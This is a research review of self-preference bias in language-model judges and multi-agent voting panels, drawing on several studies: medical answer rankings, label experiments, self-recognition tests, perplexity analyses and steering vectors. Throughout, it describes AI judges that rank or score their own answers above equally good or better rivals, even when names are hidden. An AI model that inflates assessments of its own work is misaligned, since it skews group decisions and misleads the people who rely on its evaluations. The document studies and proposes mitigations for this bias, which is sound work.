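If two answers are equally good, neither deserves to be preferred. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, built their test around such pairs. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

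Each model then compared its own answer with an equally good one, in both orders. The measure of bias is

β = (share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times) − (share of outside pairs in which it picks a preselected answer both times).

The outside pairs contain two equally good answers by other models. This baseline corrects for judges that often pick whichever answer comes first. Yang and colleagues also intend it to remove a judge's general taste in style, but it probably does not. Either answer in an outside pair can be the preselected one, so a judge that firmly prefers one answer scores a success when that answer is preselected and a failure when the other is. The baseline therefore averages half the share of outside pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it likes. A judge that likes bullet points and uses them itself would still get a positive β.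 This counts as self-preference bias here because quality does not explain it, but it does not require the judge to recognize its own work.

Eight of the 20 models significantly favored themselves, nine significantly favored others, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest value, 0.307. It picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest value, −0.229. It picked its own answer both times in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%.

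Yang and colleagues argue that stronger models often have a larger bias. Their results support the narrower claim that models that are good at judging answers have larger biases on average, but not always in their own favor. They found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its β. They also tested whether each model could recognize the better of two answers that were at least 2.5 points apart. Of the 13 models that did so at least 80% of the time, six favored themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavored themselves by more than 0.08, and three stayed within that range. Ignoring direction, the average size of the bias was 0.135 for these 13 and 0.084 for the other seven. With direction included, the average for the 13 was only 0.028, because positive and negative values partly cancel.

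The weaker judges' small values may also be misleading. Llama-3.2-3B picked the same answer in both orders so rarely that its own-answer share and its baseline were both 0.7%. When a judge chooses mostly by the order of presentation, any other bias is hard to detect.

The paired answers may not be exactly equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point threshold that separates "equal" from "unequal". In a check on deliberately difficult cases, three human experts agreed with the automatic classification 79.8% of the time. The main conclusions also held when the researchers made the threshold stricter or looser. Still, if the scoring models consistently underrate a certain kind of answer, an agent that correctly prefers its own answer of that kind will look biased.

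Step-by-step reasoning did not help much here, and among four models with a high β it sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Taking the majority of separate verdicts on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. These results probably differ from Chen and colleagues' because reasoning can uncover an error in a mathematics solution, while two equally good replies to an everyday request may contain no error to find.

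### Why the studies disagree

Chen et al. and Roytburg et al. tested many of the same models on the same benchmarks, and they disagree mostly about the baseline. Chen et al. count every undeserved verdict for a judge's own answer as harmful self-preference, while Roytburg et al. count only the part that exceeds the judge's preference for other bad answers. The first measure shows how often a judge wrongly chooses its own answer, but only the second helps to show whether authorship, or something that goes with it, makes the judge err more.

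Yang and colleagues instead study pairs with no clear winner, where taste matters more and the difficulty of finding the correct answer matters less. Roytburg and colleagues' own results are consistent with this, since the excess remained far more often for general instructions, translation and truthfulness than for mathematics. The news summaries are an exception, as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both favored the substitutes.

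The type of verdict matters too. On requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B showed a significant positive excess of 6.8 points in Roytburg and colleagues' test but a significant negative bias of 0.060 in Yang and colleagues' test. Roytburg and colleagues used only answers worse than the reference and averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders. Yang and colleagues used equal answers and counted only choices that stayed the same in both orders, which this model seldom made. Either the quality of the answers or the way verdicts were counted could have reversed the sign.

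The gap between the two studies is also smaller than their headline results suggest. Roytburg and colleagues emphasize an average across models, in which negative results cancel positive ones, while Yang and colleagues emphasize the individual models that favor themselves. The counts of significant self-preference are closer, at about half of the experiments in the first study and eight of the 20 models in the second.

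Results from other work are also mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores that ten recent models gave their own answers with the scores they gave others' answers. Before controls, GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for other differences. However, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that adjusts for answer quality and still finds that judges favor their own model family. All eight judges in the medical comparison also had a positive Answer Rank Bias, although that measure does not rule out poor judgment.

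Self-votes matter most in close counts, where the answers are often of similar quality. On open-ended questions, the loss may then be small because the runner-up is nearly as good. But when a question has one correct answer, a close vote can still decide between right and wrong. The raw harmful rate is then the better measure of the harm, whether the agent favored its own answer or repeated its original mistake when voting.

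## How far models lift their own answers in a shared ranking

The medical comparison in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* resembles a propose-then-vote system without the final vote count. Researchers at Stanford University tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, on 620 questions that practicing US physicians had submitted through the platform OpenEvidence. Each model wrote one answer per question in the role of a specialist in the relevant field, such as cardiology.

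All eight models then judged the answers to every question. Each judge saw all eight answers at once, including its own, without names and in a random order that differed between judges. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the answers from best to worst without ties. The ranking did not have to follow the scores. The researchers averaged the resulting 4,960 rankings over all questions and did not use them to choose a winning answer for each question.

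On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the outside voters did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). This lift is about 17% of the seven places an answer can move in a list of eight. Subtracting the estimated gain from an answer's position in the prompt left the average unchanged, and showing the models' names changed it little.

| Judge | Answer Rank Bias (places) | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Own-answer win rate |
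| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight lifts are statistically significant, but they differ greatly in size. GPT-5.6 Sol's win rate implies that it gave its own answers an average rank of 1.74, while the other seven judges ranked them in the middle of the list, at about 4.67. Qwen 3.8 27B lifted its own answers by only a third of a place.

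Gemini 3.7 Flash inflated its own scores the most, although both GPT models lifted their own answers further up the ranking. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each scored their own answers lower than the outside voters did but ranked them higher.

### Could the lifts be deserved?

Outside voters are a comparison group, not the truth, and with the physician review still incomplete, nothing in the results shows which judge was right about a particular answer. The average lift, however, does not depend on the outside voters being right. In any ranking of eight answers, the places average 4.5, and the eight answers together win exactly half of their comparisons with one another. Yet the eight authors ranked their own answers above 65.2% of rivals on average, which corresponds to an average place of 3.43. Whatever the true order is, the authors placed their own answers about 1.07 places too high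 on average. (This is our arithmetic from the published win rates.)

An individual model, such as Claude Opus 5, may have written answers that deserved the lift it gave them, but the models' answers cannot all have been as good as the models ranked them.

Some evidence supports peer judgments as a guide to quality. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models scored their own and one another's answers to 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. A model's average score from its peers correlated more strongly with its accuracy (0.90) than its self-score did (0.54). Part of this gap probably arises because averaging eleven judges evens out differences in strictness, while each self-score comes from a single judge. The correlations compare whole models, so they do not show that peers are right about a given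 answer.

Poor judgment could explain Qwen 3.5 122B's lift, but it does not explain most of the others. A model that ranked at random would place its own answer at 4.5 on average. The outside voters gave the answers of Opus 5, Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash better average places than that, so random ranking would have given all three a negative Answer Rank Bias. It would have given Sol a lift of only about 0.17 places, far below the observed 2.94. Only the two Qwen models wrote answers weak enough for unreliable ranking alone to explain their lifts.

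Studies that use scores face the same difficulty with weak models. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models that process both images and text grade one another's conversations, then removed each model's average quality and each judge's average generosity from the scores. All eleven models still favored themselves, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, favored itself most, by 12.9 points. But this correction does not remove the effect of a judge that cannot tell good work from bad. If such a judge gives every conversation the same score, it will appear to favor its own conversations whenever they are below average.

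In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, every positive self-preference effect disappeared after the researchers excluded two judges that barely distinguished between answers. Such judges are less likely to explain the medical result, because its largest lifts came from models whose answers ranked in the middle or near the top.

### Rubric, specialty and length

The rubric might have caused the lift if each model wrote answers that suited its own reading of the five criteria. To test this, the researchers asked the same judges to rank the answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality, without criteria. The average lift was 1.26 places, almost the same as before. Seven of the eight judges still clearly favored their own answers. The exception was Qwen 3.8 27B, whose lift of 0.16 places was too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

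Removing the rubric changed many ballots. Rankings made with and without it agreed on the order of 91.5% of answer pairs and on the top answer in 87.1% of cases, but they were identical only 16.1% of the time. The researchers attribute the changes to answers of similar quality trading places. Each judge ranked the answers only once under each condition, so some of the changes may be random variation that rerunning the same prompt would also have produced.

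The lift did not clearly depend on medical specialty. It averaged from 0.91 places for radiology questions to 1.54 for family medicine, but random groupings of the questions produced similar variation.

Judges generally ranked longer answers higher. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for the model that wrote it and its position in the prompt. For length to create an Answer Rank Bias, a model would have to write long answers and value length more than the other judges do. The evidence for this is mixed. Models lifted their longer-than-usual answers less than their other answers on the physicians' questions, but more in a second experiment with simulated consultations.

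### The other model in the family

The researchers also found that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places closer to first than judges from the other three families did. This figure includes the ballot of the model that wrote each answer, so the researchers caution that it cannot show whether the other model in the family independently favors that answer.

The two averages do allow a rough estimate, provided that the family figure gives both judges equal weight. Let *a* be the author's lift and *c* the sibling's lift of the same answer, both relative to the six judges from other families. The family figure is the average of the two lifts:

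(*a* + *c*)/2 = 1.27.

The outside voters in Answer Rank Bias are the same six judges plus the sibling. If the sibling also lifts the answer, the outside average moves closer to the author's ranking, which makes the author's bias look smaller:

*a* − *c*/7 = 1.22.

Solving the equations gives *a* ≈ 1.39 and *c* ≈ 1.16. If siblings had been neutral, the family figure would have been about 0.61. By this estimate, the sibling lifted an answer almost as far as its author did, but the averages do not show whether this happened in every family, or why. Two models from one developer might share a writing style or a view of the correct treatment.

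### Simulated consultations

The lift was about half as large in the second experiment, where the models ranked conversations. The experiment used 200 teaching cases in which a physician interviews a patient. Each of the eight models played the physician, and one Mistral model always played the patient. The physician and patient each spoke four times, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns.

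| Turns visible | Average Answer Rank Bias |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | +0.57 |
| 4 | +0.53 |
| 6 | +0.62 |
| 8 | +0.61 |

The differences between conversation lengths were not statistically significant. After eight turns, Sol again had the largest lift, but at 1.20 places, compared with 2.94 for the written answers. The researchers did not test why consultations produced smaller lifts. It may be because the same patient model wrote half the turns in every conversation, so less of the text was the candidates' own.

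In the consultations, the panel ranked Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations first after two turns and last after eight. The model's own-answer win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, as expected from the drop in quality. It still ranked its own conversations higher than the outside voters did both times, with an Answer Rank Bias of +0.62 after two turns and +0.41 after eight.

### The order without self-votes

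The published average rank of each model includes its own ballot, which is one of eight. The outside voters' average is therefore

outside mean rank = published mean rank + Answer Rank Bias/8.

The table gives this formula's results for the physicians' questions. We calculated the last column from rounded figures and from biases that the researchers had adjusted for position in the prompt. A separate calculation from the own-answer win rates agrees to within 0.03 places for every model.

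| Model | Share of all first places | Mean rank, all eight judges | Mean rank, outside voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.3% | 1.89 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 3.37 | 3.65 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.3% | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.5% | 4.39 | 4.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 4.30 | 4.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3% | 4.62 | 4.71 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.4% | 6.52 | 6.61 |
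| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.3% | 6.99 | 7.03 |

Without self-votes, Opus 5 stays first by a wide margin, and the only change in the order is that Sol drops from fourth place to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5. Sol's own ballots had improved its mean rank by 0.37 places and Sonnet 5's ballots had improved its own by 0.08, while the two were only 0.09 places apart in the published ranking. Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is only 0.04 places once self-votes are removed. The published mean ranks have no confidence intervals, so the order of these three models is uncertain.

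Leaving out self-votes does not remove every effect of the bias. Sol pushed other models' answers down on its own ballots, and those lower places still count in the other models' averages. The outside voters also include each author's sibling, which may favor the author's answer too.

The same calculation with scores changes the ranking differently. Opus 5 still leads, but on the 25-point total of the five criteria, Sonnet 5 moves from fifth to third with 20.69 points, just ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash with 20.66 and Sol with 20.64. Terra gains almost half a point because it marked its own answers more harshly than any other judge did. Dropping self-scores can therefore help the strictest judge, even if that strictness has nothing to do with self-preference.

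Self-votes had a greater effect on the number of first places. The own-answer win rates imply that Terra ranked itself first on at least 56% of its ballots and Sol on at least 26%. At least two-fifths of each model's first places came from its own ballots, whereas the share would have been one-eighth if all judges had treated it alike. Opus 5 did not depend on its own ballots in this way, because the other seven judges ranked it first about 65% of the time.

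### Counting changed winners

These averages rank the models over 620 questions, but a propose-then-vote system chooses a winner on each question separately, so Opus 5's secure lead overall does not mean that it would win every vote securely. By the formula derived earlier, Terra's average lift of 2.22 places gains it about 0.4 places in mean rank on a rival that it passes. If Opus 5's unbiased lead over Terra on a question were smaller than that, a typical lift by Terra could overturn it, unless Opus 5 also lifted its own answer. The researchers do not report how many questions were this close or how often self-votes changed the top answer.

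Gao and colleagues come closest to such a count by comparing results with and without self-rankings for six older GPT and Claude models on ten sets of questions. Removing self-rankings changed the leader on only one set, the mathematics questions mentioned earlier, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook a version of GPT-4o. It also worsened that GPT-4o model's average place on all ten sets, by 0.04 to 0.42 places. Gao and colleagues computed a separate consensus for each question, so they could have counted changed winners, but they report only the averages.

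Their results also show much smaller lifts than those in the medical comparison. They list the average place each model gave itself and the average place the other five gave it. The difference is called the Answer Rank Bias. By our calculation, it averages 0.25 places over all models and question sets, or 5% of the possible range in a list of six. It was almost zero on the GPQA science questions and highest, at 0.43 places, on a set of general questions written by GPT-4. In 17 of the 60 combinations of model and question set, the model ranked itself lower than its peers did. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear whether newer models lift their answers further or whether models have more opportunity to do so on medical questions.

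*Language Model Council* (2024), in which 20 models judged one another, describes the overall rankings with and without self-grading as "broadly identical". This too compares overall rankings, which can stay the same even if the winners of individual questions change.

Tian and colleagues ran real elections and recorded who voted for whom, but they did not recount the votes without self-votes. No published study of a propose-then-vote system appears to have done so. The individual rankings from the medical comparison would be enough for a first attempt. A researcher could count the votes on each of the 620 questions with and without self-votes, list the questions where the winner changed, and ask physicians which of the two winning answers was better.

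## Recognising one's own text and preferring what is familiar

The judges in the medical comparison favoured their own answers even when the prompt gave no names, so something in the text itself must have led each judge to rate its own answers more highly than the other judges did. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for self-preference, which are easy to confuse because all four can apply to the same answer.

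An agent may favor an answer because the prompt attributes it to the agent, or because the agent believes for some other reason that it wrote the answer. Here, "believes" means only that the agent would say that it wrote the answer if asked.

An agent can come to believe that it wrote an answer by recognizing its own style, such as a phrase or layout that it tends to use.

An agent can prefer familiar text without knowing who wrote it. An agent with this preference favours text that it would have been likely to write, and it would favour another agent's answer just as much if that answer were equally predictable to it.

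An agent may also prefer its own answer because it applies the same standards, or makes the same mistakes, when it votes as when it writes. A model that favours long lists of warnings in medical advice will write such a list and then reward it. A model that wrongly calculates 42 when it writes will probably get 42 again when it votes, and rewording the answer would not change that.

### Telling a model that an answer is its own

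The evidence on labels is the clearest, because an experimenter can change a label without changing anything else. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models each chose 20 sentences as ingredients for a story from a pool of 200, none written by a model, and repeated this 30 times. They then scored all the selections, without labels, from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that it had scored almost equally. The judge then scored each selection again, once with the label "your own selection" and once with the label "another language model".

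On average, judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher with the self-label than with the other label, whether or not the label was true. Compared with their unlabeled scores, six of the ten judges added points under the self-label and took points off under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only added points under the self-label, while GPT-5.5 only took points off under the other label. In a follow-up with 90 research proposals, the self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

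The words "your own" clearly refer to the agent being addressed, but an agent can recognise a model's name as its own only if it knows what it is called. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, beside each. On the public website, GPT-4o made the choice that favoured itself over Gemini for 98.4% of the words. Through the programming interface that developers use to build agents, the figure was 52.7%, about chance.

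The likely reason is that the website adds an instruction telling the model it is ChatGPT. When the researchers added such a line, the figure rose to 94.3%. When they told GPT-4o it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%. The assigned identity also affected GPT-4o's attitudes to developers. It favored OpenAI over Google on 97.9% of the words when told it was ChatGPT, and on 10.0% when told it was Gemini.

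Lehr and colleagues tested whether merely mentioning a name could explain this preference. The statement "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT, so the name alone could not explain it. They also told the models to be neutral, which barely reduced the bias. They take this as evidence that the models were not just playing a role, but that inference is weaker because a model might ignore the request and keep playing the role.

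The effects were smaller when the models gave advice on realistic decisions. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot 0.15 points higher on a 7-point scale if the chatbot ran on GPT rather than Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version 0.55 points lower. No model judged its own answers in these experiments, but the results suggest that showing model names to a voting panel may have little effect on an agent that doesn't know its own name. When asked which version of Claude they were, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered Claude 2.0.

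An agent may also identify its own answer from the conversation history. If it votes in the same conversation in which it wrote its answer, it can compare the candidates with its earlier text, without needing a label or the ability to recognise its own style.

### Recognizing text without a label

How well models recognize their own writing depends heavily on how they are asked. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed a model two summaries of the same news article, one of them its own, and asked which it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time (chance is 50%). GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were less accurate but still beat chance overall. All three were best at distinguishing their own summaries from human-written ones, a comparison that would not arise on a Panel made up only of models. Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries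 from those by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When GPT-4 saw only one summary at a time, it tended to say it had not written it, even when it had.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on single texts. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. All ten then had to identify which model had written each text. They were right 10.3% of the time for one length and 10.9% for the other, where guessing gives 10%. For the 500-word texts, 97.7% of their replies named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves.

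The models did no better when they only had to say whether they had written a text. They were right 82.1% of the time for short texts and 72.3% for longer ones, while a model that always said no would have been right 90% of the time. GLM-4.5 claimed to have written nearly half of the texts, while GPT-5 claimed almost none. In one recorded chain of reasoning, GPT-5 leaned toward "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Such an answer does not show whether GPT-5 could have recognised its text.

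Voters usually see the candidates together, so tests that compare two answers are more relevant to a panel. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) asked models to pick out their own answer from a pair. Accuracy among four of the newer models ranged from 8.3% for Mistral-Small-24B to 76.2% for GPT-OSS-20B.

Training appears to affect whether a model can recognize its own text. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct could do so across a range of tasks, while the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, did poorly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another possible mechanism, in which models check a text against traces in their internal activity of what they had intended to write. This might help an agent recognize its answer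 when it votes in the conversation where it wrote it, but an agent that starts a new conversation has no such traces to check.

### Perplexity and familiar text

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and choosing from these. The same probabilities can measure how predictable a finished text is to the model. For a text of *N* words, the measure is

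perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gives to a word after reading the words before it, and the last *p* belongs to word *N*.

Suppose a model reads "Rinse it with vinegar" and gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.16, which gives a perplexity of 1.58. If the text says "using" instead of "with", and the model gives that word a probability of only 0.05, the product falls to 0.016 and the perplexity rises to 2.81, although the advice is the same. The first version is more familiar to the model. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for it, because the model generated the text from words to which it gave high probability.

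In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025; first version 2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri tested whether this explains self-preference. They had eight models judge pairs of answers from 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, in which people had already compared answers by two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight models.

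The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they tested the familiarity explanation on the six weaker models. Four of these favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. These four also treated their own answers much like other models' answers when the difference in perplexity was the same. If authorship had mattered apart from familiarity, their own answers should have won more often.

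These four models may have been too weak to recognize their own writing, in which case the result is weak evidence about models that can. One of them, oasst-pythia-12b, also fits the explanation poorly, because it strongly favored predictable text yet slightly undervalued its own answers on the researchers' measure. Perplexities are unavailable for two other models, including GPT-4, which had the largest bias.

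The researchers interpret the experiment with story ingredients as some evidence against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference. Each of the ten models had a characteristic taste, and a simple classifier could identify which one had made a selection 50.7% of the time. Yet without labels, the judges' apparent preference for their own selections disappeared under controls. But every selection used sentences from the same pool, shown in random order, which removed most of what makes one model's prose more predictable to it than another's. The researchers also did not measure perplexity.

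The same result is harder to reconcile with shared standards. Each model had picked the ingredients for a story that it rated most useful, so a model that applied the same standards when judging should have preferred its own selections. But the effect varied considerably between judges, so an average near zero doesn't rule out shared standards in individual models.

### Separating style from shared mistakes

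Shared mistakes are easiest to study when each question has a correct answer. Mahbub and Feng used multiple-choice questions about long passages, and each answer consisted of a chosen option and a reason. They took cases where the judge had chosen the wrong option and its rival the right one, and had each model write a reason for the other's option. The judge then saw both options with the new reasons.

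The judge should have stayed with the wrong option if the shared mistake mattered most, and moved to the option with its own reason if style or familiarity did. The three larger models moved toward the correct option, while the two smaller ones favored the wrong one more strongly. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models are more able to recognize their own writing and favor it. But larger models probably write better reasons, so a simpler possibility is that all five judges favored whichever option had the more convincing reason.

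Roytburg and colleagues limited the substitution test to substitutes with the same wrong result, and two large models still favored their own answers. A shared wrong result cannot explain that preference, but the reasoning can differ even when the results match, so this check does not rule out every shared mistake.

### Does recognition cause preference?

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. This can explain self-preference in an anonymous vote only if the agent can recognise its own answer and rates it more highly as a result. Some models can recognise their own answers when shown answers in pairs, but the evidence that recognition raises their ratings is mostly correlational.

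Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training the finished models further on a small set of examples, to pick their own summary from a pair. The training used summaries of 500 news articles. Recognition accuracy rose to over 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with it. The effect carried over to articles from a different news source.

Mahbub and Feng later found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference across about 6,700 cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong. The link is much less clear when one compares the four newer models mentioned above:

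| Model | Identified its own answer | Preferred its own wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.2% | 71.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% | 39.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3% | 73.2% |

Mistral-Small favored its own wrong answers about as often as GPT-OSS-20B and Kimi K2 did, and far more often than GLM-4.5-Air did, yet it almost never identified its own answer correctly. Its recognition score is so low that it may have been habitually choosing by position or mistaking the rival's answer for its own. Its preference does not seem to come from correctly recognizing its own work.

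Recognition and preference could also rise together because a model uses the same judgment to identify its own answer as it does to pick the best one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites a study by Davidson and colleagues in which models, asked to identify their own answer, chose the one they considered best. If so, preference determines the recognition score, and a correlation between the two is not evidence that recognition causes preference.

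Panickssery and colleagues considered a different form of reverse causation. They checked whether fine-tuning had made the models write better summaries and found that it had not. This leaves open whether a model that can't reliably identify its own summary picks the one it rates highest.

The fine-tuning result is better evidence, because the models were trained on recognition first and their preferences changed afterwards. But in both tests the model was shown two summaries of an article and asked to reply "1" or "2". A model trained to give the number of its own summary in one test may have kept doing so in the other, without rating that summary any higher than before. Training also made the models more confident in their choices, which would push both scores further from 50%.

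As a control, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned other copies of the models to compare length, vowel counts or readability, to choose at random, or to always reply "1". When self-preference was plotted against self-recognition, these copies fell on the same line as those trained on recognition. The researchers take this as a sign that fine-tuning itself did not distort the relationship. It could also mean that many kinds of training move both scores together, in which case recognition would have no special role.

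The correlation within individual pairs of summaries did not change consistently either. On one set of articles, the rank correlation between a model's confidence that it had written a summary and its preference for that summary rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 after the full training, but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues say their experiments support the causal claim but do not fully establish it.

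It is also uncertain whether the original models were biased towards their own text. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary task without fine-tuning, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own weaker summaries a win probability 18 to 23 percentage points lower than they gave other models' weaker summaries. The quality labels in that test came from GPT-5, which may have its own biases, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if recognising their own text made models prefer it.

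### Changing recognition or preference directly

A stronger test would change only whether the judge recognises its own answer. Mahbub and Feng found that replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms reduced both recognition and preference, but such a change also makes the text less predictable to the judge, so lower familiarity could explain the drop in preference equally well.

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it runs to push its output in a chosen direction. *From Implicit to Explicit* reports that Ackerman and colleagues extracted one from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that could make the model accept or deny that it had written any given text.

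*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) built vectors to change which summary Llama-3.1-8B preferred when it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families decided which of its choices were justified. The table gives the share of choices that each method reversed when the prompt did not say who wrote each summary. The last row is for ordinary fine-tuning, for which the paper gives a single set of results.

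| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vector from averaged differences | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Vector from optimization | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | 49% | 11% | 8% |

An ideal method would reverse every vote in the first column of figures and none in the others. The vector from averaged differences reversed nearly all the model's votes for itself, whether or not they were deserved, and left most of its votes for GPT-3.5 unchanged. It seems to have pushed the model toward GPT-3.5's summary regardless of quality. The optimized vector reversed about half of the model's correct decisions. Fine-tuning removed less of the bias but reversed far fewer correct decisions.

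These results show that researchers can change self-preference by intervening inside a model, but Barzdukas and colleagues measured votes, not recognition. A more direct test of whether recognition causes self-preference would apply Ackerman and colleagues' vector while a model judges quality. If making the model deny authorship also removed its preference for its own answers, without changing its judgments of other models' answers, the evidence for a causal link would be much stronger.

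The label experiments so far give good evidence that an agent can score an answer higher because it believes the answer is its own. They don't show that agents form this belief when the answers carry no names. Familiarity could produce both the preference and the recognition, since a model might identify its own text by how predictable the text is to it. Recognition could also add to a preference that familiarity has already created.

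The four explanations make different predictions. Those in the table are based on the assumptions that only one explanation applies and that a paraphrase changes the wording of the voter's own answer but keeps its content. A sibling is another model from the voter's family.

| Explanation | Names hidden | Own answer paraphrased | Answer by a sibling model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Told or believes that the answer is its own | Bias disappears, unless the agent can find its answer in the conversation | No change while the label or belief remains | No bias, unless the agent mistakes the answer for its own or favors its developer's name |
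| Recognizes its own style | Bias remains | Bias shrinks if the paraphrase removes the features that the agent recognizes | Bias only if the styles are similar enough to confuse |
| Finds the text familiar | Bias remains | Bias shrinks if the new wording is less predictable to the agent | Bias to the extent that the agent finds the sibling's text predictable |
| Shares the answer's standards or mistakes | Bias remains | Bias remains | Bias where the siblings have the same standards or make the same mistakes |

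## Hiding who wrote which answer

The easiest remedy for self-preference bias is to remove the names from the list of answers. The argument is that an agent can favor its own answer only if it knows which one it wrote, so hiding the names removes the bias by removing that knowledge.

The medical comparison contradicts this conclusion, because all eight judges favored their own answers in lists without names, but it does not show where the argument goes wrong. The judges may have recognized their own text, so that removing the names did not conceal who wrote each answer. Or they may have favored text that suited them without knowing who wrote it, in which case the bias never depended on knowing the author.

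Hiding who wrote an answer may fail to prevent self-preference for different reasons in different models. In Mahbub and Feng's tests, GPT-OSS-20B could often recognize its own answer without a name attached, while Mistral-Small almost never could but still favored its own wrong answers. Better concealment might help with GPT-OSS-20B but probably not with Mistral-Small.

The argument also assumes that an agent will favor an answer it knows is its own, but in debates between agents, labels have more often had the opposite effect.

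### Four ways to hide an author

Developers use "anonymized" and "blinded" for several different changes to what a voter sees. Here, anonymization means removing names and phrases such as "your answer" without changing the text of the answers.

Shuffling puts the answers in a new random order for each voter. Without it, an answer's position can reveal who wrote it even when the list is anonymous, for example if agent 2 always finds its own answer under "Solution 2". Shuffling also prevents a habit of choosing the first item from helping the same agent every time. The order can still affect a single ballot, and these effects even out only over many ballots.

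With a fresh context, the agent votes in a new conversation that contains the question and the candidate answers but none of its earlier work, so it cannot look up which answer it wrote.

The most thorough change is to have another model reword all the answers so that their phrasing and layout no longer show which agent wrote each one. It is the only one of these changes that alters the answers the voters judge.

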